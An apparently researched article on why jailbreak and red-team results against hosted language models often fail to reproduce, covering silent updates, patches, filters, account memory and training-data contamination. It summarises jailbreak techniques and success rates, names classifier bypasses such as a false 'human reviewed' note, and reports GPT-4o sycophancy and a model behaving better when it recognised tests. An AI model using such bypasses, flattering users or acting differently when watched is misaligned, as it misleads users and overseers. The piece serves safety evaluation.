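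In the earlier example, the model starts to answer 12% of the time because the refusal token's score is 2 points higher. If the software picks the answer token whenever the random number is below 0.12, and the seed produces 0.10, the model will answer on every repeat with that seed. Then the operator adds a sentence to the system prompt that widens the gap to 3 points, which cuts the probability of an answer to about 5%. The same seed still produces 0.10, but that is now above the cutoff, so the model refuses. A temperature of 0 also can't guarantee the same result after a change, because it selects the highest-scoring token under the current system.

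OpenAI recognised the problem in November 2023, when it introduced a seed setting and a `system_fingerprint`, a code returned with each answer. A different code meant that OpenAI had changed something on its side that could affect the output. In *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), OpenAI promised "(mostly) consistent" outputs. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, warns that answers often vary somewhat even when both the seed and the fingerprint match.

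A different fingerprint doesn't prove an update either. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user sent four requests to the snapshot `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` and got one fingerprint three times and another once. The sample is tiny, but it shows that one name could return two fingerprints within a short test, presumably because different servers had different configurations.

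### March and June 2023

The best-known measurement of drift comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They used a temperature of 0.1 and the default system prompt. In one test, they asked 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, first on their own and then inside a popular jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story. They labelled the responses to the plain questions by hand. The table gives the share of questions that each snapshot answered.

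| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Question inside the jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

The drop in GPT-4's jailbreak rate, from 78% to 31%, is far too large to be due to chance. The GPT-3.5 differences of 4 and 6 points could well be due to chance, since the test had only 100 questions. A red team that repeated the March jailbreak on the June GPT-4 would have got less than half the original success rate. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4 in June, but from outside they couldn't tell whether it was in the model's weights or in the system around them.

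"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" measured how often two runs of the same model version gave different answers, which many later studies of drift have not done. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. Two runs of the March version differed on only 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. Most of the 27% was therefore a real difference between versions.

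The study shows how much can change when an operator moves an alias from one snapshot to the next. It doesn't show that a snapshot changed after release, because the snapshots had different dates in their names.

### Changed behaviour and lost capability

The paper attracted attention mainly for another finding, that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that the drop was a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which operators don't repeat for an existing model. They do regularly fine-tune the model afterwards, which is cheaper and can bring out or suppress a capability.

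The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, so "yes" was always the correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite", without either really checking. Chen and colleagues' revised test, the source of the 84% and 51%, contains 500 numbers of each kind. The June model called 99.7% of them composite, which by itself gives a score of about 50%. The March model's 84% suggests some real skill, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not find. Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the composite numbers were chosen. The revised test drew them at random, so many were divisible by 2 or 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with such small factors.

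The code test had a similar flaw, because its scoring rule made an improvement look like a collapse. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%.

The objection doesn't apply to the jailbreak result, because red teams set out to measure behaviour. If GPT-4 answers 31% of the disguised questions instead of 78%, users who try that jailbreak get fewer harmful answers, even if the model could still write them. The objection does mean that an operator who can't reproduce a reported attack has learned only that this prompt failed. The knowledge that the jailbreak drew on is probably still in the weights, and a reworded prompt may still work. In a talk later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor summed up their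 finding as "Slightly different prompts needed to elicit capability".

A passing test result is no more reliable after an update than a failing one. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, an ICML 2026 machine-learning paper, uses a proof and experiments to argue that black-box tests cannot reliably establish whether a model will stay aligned, meaning safe and honest, after its operator updates it. Two models that give the same answers today can respond differently to the same further training.

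### Ten models called deepseek-chat

Some operators do announce what they change. DeepSeek upgraded the model behind the name `deepseek-chat` ten times between May 2024 and December 2025. Two of the upgrades came a week apart, on 22 and 29 September 2025. A tester who found a jailbreak on the 21st and retried it on the 30th would have missed the version released in between. In April 2026 the company pointed the name at a mode of its new V4 Flash model and said it would discontinue the name in July.

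DeepSeek published a date and a version for each upgrade, so these were not silent updates in the sense used here. A tester who recorded the date can look up which version they tested. But if a paper reports an attack on "deepseek-chat" in 2025 without an exact date, the version attacked could be any of six.

A version number in the name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same either. The weights behind `deepseek-v4-flash` changed in July 2026, and in September DeepSeek retired that model and temporarily sent requests for it to the newer V4.1 Flash. This kept code written for the old model working, as intended. Most customers would rather have a better model than an error message, but an error would be more useful to a tester trying to repeat an attack, because it would show that the old model was gone.

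Operators eventually switch off many model names, which then return an error, and nobody can repeat an attack on them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a May 2026 notice for `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` and `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`. Sometimes another host keeps the model available for longer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Even if the other host runs the same weights, its filters and serving software may differ.

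### What operators disclose

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of how well outsiders can follow such changes. It covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and seven hosts that serve models from several developers. The scorecard rates the nine companies on 29 questions worth up to 37 points in total. They scored 16.4 points on average, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

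| What the rater looked for | Companies that provide it |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A documented name that users can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A public list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to link an API response to the version evaluated | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot currently behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

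The last row covers only the companies that also run a chatbot. Eight of the nine keep a public changelog, but these mostly record launches and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes to an existing model's behaviour.

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 reports detailed scores for systems it calls `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers a snapshot called `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The document doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores, so a red team that gets a worse result from the API can't tell whether it has contradicted OpenAI's findings or tested a different system.

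Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. In its document for Claude Opus 4.7, it reports that it ran evaluations on the final released snapshot, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions. Outsiders still have to trust the name that the API returns, because no company in the sample offers a public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers handling a request are the ones it evaluated.

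One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and attached a quotation and a source to every score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores and whether similar evidence had received similar scores. This helps catch errors, but it doesn't show that a second rater starting from scratch would have reached the same totals. The zeros are probably more reliable than the average, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples to each zero and the average also depends on how many points each question carries.

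Operators can technically make changes detectable, at least for part of the system. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployed model by a content hash, a code computed from the model's files. A tester who records the hash can later check that the host is serving an identical copy.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, also from ICML 2026, reached much the same conclusion after reviewing public documentation from seven developers and six hosts. None of these 13 providers publicly documented both the full chain from the version it evaluated to the version it serves and a clear account of which changes would lead it to evaluate again.

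That study also ran four small tests on live systems. One looked at replies that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, which a judge that only looks for refusals could misread. Another compared DeepSeek V3 across different endpoints (the addresses that programs send requests to), and a third compared languages within a single deployment. The fourth ran for 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the date. The researchers could not attribute the differences to a particular cause, because no public information linked the deployed systems to a specific evaluated version. In the 30-day test, batching alone could also have changed some answers, so a changed answer does not necessarily mean that the operator updated anything.

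### Missing proof of sameness and proof of change

A zero on the scorecard means that outsiders can't confirm that two tests reached the same system. A company could freeze every component for a year, publish nothing about it, and still score zero on these questions. Abraham and Bucknall say explicitly that a low score is not evidence of misconduct or of an intent to deceive.

The clearest evidence that a system has changed is the operator's own record, such as DeepSeek's. Without one, testers have to infer a change from behaviour, which is harder and tells them less about the cause. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond over 20 turns to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It reports that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour completely reversed when `gpt-5-chat-latest` was tested through the API two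 months apart. That name is an alias, so an ordinary update would explain the result, but the test can't confirm that an update was the cause.

They also found large differences between the API and the ChatGPT app, even though OpenAI describes these API names as a way to evaluate the models used in the app. With GPT-4o, harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. Each figure is based on 14 conversations. If a red team finds a failure in the app, an operator who tries to repeat it through the API may therefore get a different result, even on the same day.

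*The name is not the model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, casts some doubt on whether a dated name offers better protection than an alias. Its author sent the same 100 harmful requests to a Gemini model directly through Google and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies. A panel of 11 models judged 57% of the OpenRouter replies harmful and 12% of the Google ones. Turning off Google's adjustable safety filters made almost no difference, so they don't explain the gap. Over twelve days, five runs through OpenRouter with the same dated version gave success rates of 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%.

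The fall from 57% to 19% is too large to be sampling noise. However, these five figures count only replies in which the model wrote a tag to accept the request. If the model began to comply in ordinary prose without the tag, the rate would fall even though it refused no more often. The author tested one model through one intermediary and makes no claim about which component differed. The post shows that measured behaviour can differ greatly under the same dated name, but leaves open whether Google, OpenRouter or the output format was responsible.

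*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that neither Chen and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues state the smallest change their measurements could reliably detect. Without that figure, readers can't rule out that a study found no drift because it was too small to detect it.

In the Monday and Thursday case, the lack of public proof is not evidence that the operator quietly fixed the flaw, nor is the unchanged model name evidence that the attack never worked.

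## How use and testing change the system being tested

In the Monday and Thursday example, the tester sent the successful prompt to the operator, and that alone could explain why it failed three days later. Staff who try to reproduce a reported attack may be testing a system that a colleague has already changed because of the report.

A developer can fix a reported flaw within a day. In July 2025 testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They combined two conventional software flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the problem within one business day of the report. An outside team would have had about a day to check the 50%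 figure on the live product.

In some red-teaming campaigns, developers change the system between rounds of testing. From May 2025, the UK's AISI probed a prototype of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI probed again. The two teams met roughly every week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in the product, some to repairs in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. This is a sensible way to improve a system, but a single success rate for the whole campaign would average over a series of systems, most of which no longer exist.

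### A published attack that stopped working

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) was designed to make jailbreak results repeatable by publishing the prompts, replies and scores, which many researchers withhold. The benchmark has 100 harmful goals and includes prompts from four attacks. One attack, GCG, uses a model's weights to search for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply with a request. The strings mostly look like gibberish. The researchers found the strings on Vicuna, an open-weight model, and sent them unchanged to two dated OpenAI snapshots at temperature 0. GCG achieved 47% of the goals on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4.

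After the prompts came out, GCG's success rate on the GPT models dropped to about 5% in a test dated 5 June 2024. Chao and colleagues thought this was "likely due to safety patches". Nearly all of the drop must have been on GPT-3.5, since GCG's success rate on GPT-4 was 4% to begin with.

The researchers are probably right that something changed at OpenAI. A fall from 47 goals in 100 to about five is much too large to be chance. The judge was an open-weight Llama 3 model, which OpenAI couldn't alter, and anyone can rescore the original test from the saved replies. OpenAI also had the opportunity to make a change, because the researchers had shared the prompts with leading AI companies before publishing them. They hoped that developers would train models on the prompts.

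But the evidence that OpenAI targeted these prompts is mostly the timing. OpenAI could have added a general filter against gibberish for unrelated reasons, or changed some other part of the system around the weights, and the June result would look the same. An outsider could have narrowed this down by generating fresh GCG strings and sending them alongside the published ones. If the fresh strings had still worked on nearly half the goals, OpenAI had probably blocked the published prompts specifically. If both sets had failed, the change was broader. Even then, only OpenAI's records could show what changed and why.

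The evidence for a second suspected patch in the benchmark is weaker. A popular hand-written jailbreak template achieved 90% of the goals on Vicuna and none on either GPT model, and Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had patched it because it was so well known. But the template also achieved none on Llama 2, an open-weight model that nobody else can patch once a researcher has downloaded it. Meta may have trained Llama 2 against the template before release, or the model may just refuse a lot of requests, since it turned down more than 60% of a set of harmless ones on the same topics. The GPT models' scores of zero don't show that the template had ever worked on them.

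### Blocking the prompt and fixing the weakness

Chao and colleagues also tested defences on Vicuna, and their results show how a filter can change an attack's success rate while the model's weights stay the same. One defence measures a prompt's perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model, and rejects prompts that score too high. The table gives the share of the 100 goals that each attack achieved.

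| Attack on Vicuna | No filter | With the perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 3% |
| PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request | 69% | 69% |
| The popular hand-written template | 90% | 90% |
| A template plus a string found by random search | 89% | 88% |

The other three attacks worked almost exactly as before, but a tester who repeated only GCG would see a drop from 80% to 3% and might well conclude that Vicuna had become much safer.

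A better filter also catches prompts that resemble the reported one. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works for six jailbreak strategies and three models, including GPT-4o. For each strategy, a language model summarises how one successful example works and writes 1,000 imitations of it for other harmful goals. The researchers then train an input classifier on the imitations and on harmless queries from real users, and set its threshold so that the refusal rate stays about the same as before.

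On new prompts using the same six strategies, the success rate fell by an average of 99.6%. On variants the classifier had not seen, such as the same trick with a different code, it fell by 93.6%. Both are large improvements, but the share of the original success rate that remained was 16 times higher for the variants (6.4% against 0.4%). Peng and colleagues also tried having a language model write text patterns to match against incoming prompts. These worked well on the original strategies after one example, but lost much more of their effect on the variants.

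Suppose an attack worked half the time before such a fix. By these averages, it would now work 0.2% of the time, and a variant would work about 3.2% of the time. If the operator's staff send 100 prompts of the original kind, they have about an 82% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who sends 100 prompts of the variant kind has about a 96% chance of at least one success. The fix, like any filter, leaves the weakness in the model's weights.

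The fix can also change results unrelated to the reported attack. All five defences that Peng and colleagues tried increased refusals of harmless queries, although the best one did so only slightly. A second tester may find that a different, unreported prompt has also stopped working.

A fix can address one weakness or a whole class of attack. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers found that a note falsely claiming a human had reviewed the content could get a request past Anthropic's early classifiers, and Anthropic patched that weakness. When the testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them, the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. A black-box tester who resends either reported prompt would see only that it no longer works.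 To find out which kind of fix the operator made, the tester has to try new variants written after the fix.

### How filters keep up with new attacks

Operators can block an attack even if the tester never reports it. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* describes a Cisco system that collects new research papers and security posts every night. Software scores each one on factors such as the attack's practicality and the source's credibility, then passes the highest-scoring ones to human analysts. The analysts can write a signature, a rule that matches the attack's typical wording, and check it against a large store of past prompts to make sure it doesn't block legitimate ones. Signatures can be deployed quickly. It takes longer to generate many examples of the attack and retrain the classifier on them. Releasing the new classifier takes days to weeks because the team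 first runs it alongside the old one and compares their decisions.

The result of repeating an attack can therefore depend on how long the second team waits. In the first days after publication, the attack may still work word for word. Once the signature is out, the published wording fails but a paraphrase may succeed, and after the classifier's release both may fail. Two teams that repeat the attack a week apart could correctly reach different conclusions about whether paraphrasing helps.

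Cisco's team also uses customers' prompts with their permission, and has people label borderline cases. Red teams produce many such cases because they make small changes to a prompt until it gets through. On a platform that works this way, a red team's prompts could help train the next filter even if the team reports nothing.

An operator may be able to block a reported attack without training anything. After redeploying Claude Fable 5, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit suspected cyber jailbreaks and warned that its classifiers "might change over time in response to feedback". It also described an adjustable safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Widening it further could block an attack that had been getting through, along with some similar harmless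 requests.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Ordinary users can change a model's weights too, though more slowly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

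In one stage of training, OpenAI has the model write several responses to a prompt, rates them, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

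Adding a second signal can change which reply training favours, even if the first signal's scores stay the same. In a made-up example, the main signal scores a candid reply at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.4, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the candid reply. Training on an equal average of the two signals favours the flattering reply, by 0.65 to 0.60.

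OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, showed nothing alarming. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy, which none of the tests required for release measured. OpenAI trusted the test results over the experts' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, quoted in the developer forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

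For anyone testing ChatGPT that week, the timetable matters as much as the cause.

| April 2025 | What answered as GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before the 24th | The earlier version, apart from the users in the A/B test |
| 24th to 25th | The earlier version or the update, as the rollout proceeded |
| 25th to 27th | The update |
| From late on the 27th | The update with a changed system prompt, meant to reduce the sycophancy |
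| 28th to 29th | The update or the earlier version, as the rollback proceeded |
| After the rollback | The earlier version |

A red team that found GPT-4o encouraging a reckless decision on the 26th could have repeated the test on the 30th and found nothing wrong. The team would probably have recorded the same model name both times. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that it explained too little in its release notes about what had changed. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

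Large chatbots usually learn from their users this way, through a training run followed by an update. The failure also did not require an attacker, whereas OpenAI's safety tests focused on harm caused by malicious users.

### What an account remembers

OpenAI noticed in some cases that stored memories of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. With memory, a test can change the conditions of the next test within seconds. In the notation for a single attack, m is the stored state, x the input and y the reply. After each exchange the service may update what it has stored:

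`m′ = U(m, x, y)`

U is the rule that decides what to keep. It may save a fact about the user or a summary of the conversation, or it may save nothing, in which case m′ = m. The next attempt runs with m′, so its outcome can depend on what the tester asked before and how the model replied. The attempts are then no longer independent, and the earlier formula for the chance of at least one success doesn't hold. The general version is

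`P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K)`

where p₂ is the chance that the second attempt succeeds given that the first failed, p₃ the chance that the third succeeds given that the first two failed, and so on.

Three testers each make ten attempts at a hypothetical attack that works 20% of the time on a fresh account. The first opens a fresh account for every attempt. The second uses a single account on a service that records a refused request, which makes the model more cautious and lowers the chance of success on each later attempt to 5%. The third also uses a single account, but on a service that stores the tester's claim to be a doctor, which raises the chance on later attempts to 40%.

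| Accounts used | First attempt | Each later attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh accounts | 20% | 20% | 89% |
| One account that remembers the refusal | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| One account that remembers the claimed job | 20% | 40% | 99% |

The prompt, the weights and the number of attempts are the same in every row. If the last tester reports the attack, operator staff who try it on a fresh account will find it harder to trigger than the report suggests, even with the exact prompt.

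The order of attacks matters for the same reason. Suppose a team always runs attack A before attack B on the same account. If A leaves something in memory, the team learns only how well B works after A. Randomizing the order doesn't prevent this effect, but it lets the team measure it. The team could take 200 fresh accounts and choose at random which half gets A first. Say B succeeds on 20 of the 100 accounts where it comes first and on 8 of the 100 where it comes second. A gap of that size would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, so A probably makes B less effective. B's success rate on a fresh account is about 20%, but pooling the two groups would give 14%, which is too low for B on a fresh account and too high for B after A.

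A simpler approach is to reset the stored state before every attempt, by deleting the memories and starting a new conversation or by opening a new account. But a black-box tester can't confirm that a reset removed everything, because the operator may keep records that the user can't see or delete, including flags for suspicious behaviour. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts. By the end of the campaign, AISI's search for a universal jailbreak was setting off many moderation flags, and an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing. New accounts may not be a neutral baseline either, since an operator might watch them more closely than accounts with a long, unremarkable history.

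### Agents that write their own instructions

An AI agent can store more than facts about a user. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers on agents that change themselves in response to experience. It divides what can change into the model's weights, its memory, its tools and skills (saved, reusable procedures), and the workflow that decides which step or agent comes next. After a task, the agent's software proposes changes based on what happened and selects at most one to commit. For such an agent, U includes the choice of which change, if any, to keep.

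That choice usually favours whatever worked. For example, an agent running jobs on a company's test server might find that they finish sooner if it skips a confirmation step. It might save the shortcut as a skill and, months later, use it on the live server, where the confirmation step protects customers' data. Nobody attacked the agent, and the shortcut was harmless on the test server. Chen, Feng and colleagues consider this a general pattern, in which legitimate information becomes unsafe because the agent later reuses it more widely or gives it more authority than intended. They call it a possible mechanism and do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

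The survey cites experiments in which web-browsing agents and agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings became less safe after gathering experience from harmless tasks. These experiments don't establish how large the effect is in commercial products, but they do make a red-team result on a newly installed agent poor evidence about the same agent after three months of work, even if the operator hasn't changed the model or the filters.

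Stored state also makes it harder to tell whether a fix has worked. Suppose a red team plants a malicious instruction in an agent's memory, and the agent uses it while writing a summary and a new skill. The operator deletes the original memory, the team repeats the attack, and it fails. But the skill may still contain the instruction, and the agent may follow it when a suitable task comes up. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out that one successful run is enough to demonstrate an attack, but demonstrating a repair requires checking every place from which the influence could return. They found little research that retests repaired agents once they have resumed learning.

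A team that runs the agent on its own machines can deal with much of this by copying the memory and skill files before the first attempt and restoring the copy before each later one. If the operator stores the files, the team depends on whatever reset the operator offers.

### Weights trained on live use

Some operators retrain a model on users' reactions far more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The code editor Cursor includes a model called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, Cursor's developers described training Tab on whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions, and releasing new checkpoints several times a day. A red team that spread 200 attempts over an afternoon could be averaging results from several sets of weights. Tab's schedule isn't evidence that operators of general chatbots update their models as often, since an accepted code edit is a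 quick and fairly clear sign of success.

The standard warning about live learning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Tay is a weaker example than its reputation suggests, because some of its worst posts only repeated what users had told it to repeat. It was also a very different kind of system from today's language models.

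### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects a test, even if S and m are unchanged. Red-team scenarios often contain signs that they are artificial, such as an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave or a company email archive with only three messages. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output during safety tests sometimes included statements that it might be being tested. When researchers there suppressed the internal signals associated with detecting a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

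The giveaway is part of the input x, so a tester who sends exactly the same input again also sends the giveaway, and the result may reproduce. It may not reproduce when someone rebuilds the situation instead. For example, a customer might report that an agent deleted real files, and the operator's staff might recreate the incident in a sandbox with invented files. If the agent recognises the sandbox and behaves well, the staff will record that they could not reproduce the failure.

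## What hidden training data keeps testers from knowing

A test can also mislead if the test prompt was in the model's training data. Suppose a red team sends a published jailbreak and gets a refusal. The developer may have taught the model to resist attacks of that kind, or may have trained it on that specific prompt. A tester with only black-box access can't tell which from the refusal.

Developers have good reasons to train on known attacks, and Chao and colleagues hoped they would do so with the JailbreakBench prompts. This training makes a model safer against those prompts, but they then become a poor test of how it handles other prompts. Just as contamination usually raises a model's score on a test of ability, training a model to refuse the prompts in a red-team test lowers the attack success rate and makes the system look safer than it is.

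Let c be the share of test prompts that were in the safety training data. The attack success rate by attempts is then

`measured rate = c × r_seen + (1 − c) × r_new`

where r_seen is the success rate on prompts from the training data and r_new is the rate on all the others. If 60% of the prompts were in the data, and the model complies with 1% of those and 30% of the rest, the measured rate is 12.6%. A model with no contamination that complies with 12.6% of everything gets the same score. An attacker who writes new prompts would succeed more than twice as often on the contaminated model, and a tester who doesn't know c can't tell the two models apart from the score.

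### Searching for a prompt in the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test prompts, usually by matching short sequences of words. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran this check before testing their own models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. The models had learned refusals from Tülu 3, a public post-training dataset that includes jailbreaks gathered online.

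Their test splits each text into every possible run of eight consecutive tokens. It flags a test prompt if more than half of the prompt's tokens lie in runs that also occur in a single training prompt. If a 40-token prompt shares one unbroken stretch of 25 tokens with a training prompt, the overlap is 62.5%, so the test flags it. But if someone copies all 40 tokens from a training prompt and then replaces every eighth one, no run of eight survives, and the overlap drops to zero although the meaning may have hardly changed.

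The researchers began with 6,532 prompts from seven public sources and removed 194 using this test and a search for exact copies. Nearly all of the 194 were jailbreaks built on a template, a fixed text that can be wrapped around any harmful request. When one prompt matched, the researchers also removed every other prompt with the same template, 46 more in total. In all, they dropped 18 of the 114 HarmBench templates. Using the unfiltered set would have meant testing these models partly on their own training data.

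The method misses paraphrases, and it flagged some short harmful prompts only because they resembled harmless ones in the training data. Chang and colleagues searched only the post-training data, from which the models learned to refuse, and not the 100 billion tokens of pre-training text.

A tester of a closed model can't run even this imperfect check, because they have the test prompts but nothing to compare them with.

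### What rewritten and new prompts can establish

Without the data, a tester can still compare published prompts with rewritten versions that make the same requests in different words. If the published versions succeed in 5 of 100 attempts and the rewritten ones in 30 of 100, the refusals almost certainly depend on the wording, because chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The developer may have trained on the published prompts, but a filter that blocks their exact text, perhaps added after disclosure, would have the same effect. Rewriting may also have accidentally made the attack stronger.

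The tester can check whether the rewritten prompts are simply better attacks by trying both versions on a control, such as an open-weight model that predates the original prompts' publication. If rewriting lowers the success rate on the control from 40% to 35% but raises it on the closed model from 5% to 30%, the rewritten versions are probably not just better attacks. The comparison needs many prompts because models differ a lot in how they respond to any single one.

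If the published and rewritten prompts both fail, the defence works against prompts that differ from the published ones at least as much as the rewritten ones do. It may not work against prompts that differ much more, because a developer can train on rewritten versions too, as Peng and colleagues did with their filter.

Prompts that a tester writes from scratch after a model's release can't have been in the training data of the released weights, so their success rate directly estimates r_new. That rate is more useful to anyone worried about attackers who don't rely on published material, but it doesn't explain why the published prompts failed. "New" is also a matter of degree, since people who write jailbreaks borrow from the ones they know. And a prompt may not stay new once the tester sends it to a hosted model, because the operator may keep it and train a later version on it.

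### The same training, run again

Even a tester who could read all the training data would probably not know which jailbreaks work. In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues tested whether a second model, pre-trained on the same data and given the same safety training, would fail on the same prompts as the first.

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public set of small language models pre-trained on 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of text together with the choices about how to filter it, remove duplicates and mix the sources. For each recipe, DataDecide has three models with a billion parameters that differ only in their pre-training seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. The researchers gave each of these 75 models the same safety post-training twice, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

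Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts at a temperature of 1, for about 9.6 million responses across all models. The WildGuard classifier labelled the refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt was the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals. The researchers then correlated these rates across prompts for pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that prompts that work better on one model also work better on the other, in exact proportion.

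Twenty responses give only a rough failure rate, so even two identical models would not correlate at 1. The researchers corrected for this with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

`corrected r = measured r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b)`

Here ρ is a model's reliability, estimated from how well the failure rates in one half of its responses match those in the other half. For models that shared a recipe and a pre-training run, the measured correlation averaged 0.930 and the reliabilities were around 0.945, so the corrected correlation is about 0.984.

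The table shows averages over all 25 recipes. A prompt "nearly always works" if the model fails on it at least nine times in ten. The last column covers pairs of templates where one beats the other by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, and shows how often the order reverses on the other model.

| What the two models share, besides safety training | Correlation | A prompt that nearly always works on one also does on the other | A template's lead reverses |
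|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pre-training run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pre-training run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pre-training seeds.

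Knowing the seed wouldn't help much either. The researchers pre-trained one of the models twice more from its own seed, with the same data in the same order. The average correlation among the original and the two reruns was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from the same recipe with different seeds. Pre-training evidently isn't exactly repeatable. In a separate trial, runs with identical settings had slightly different weights after the first step. A likely cause is again rounding that varies with the order of additions, and the small differences then grow over tens of thousands of steps.

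### How much the data does explain

The training data had a much larger effect on how often a model failed. Chang and colleagues took each model's average failure rate over all the jailbreak prompts and divided the variation among the 150 models by source. The data recipe accounted for 49% of it, the particular pre-training run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The 49% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. Even so, a single model isn't a good guide to its recipe. When the researchers ranked two recipes by testing one model from each, they got the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged by the average of all six models per recipe.

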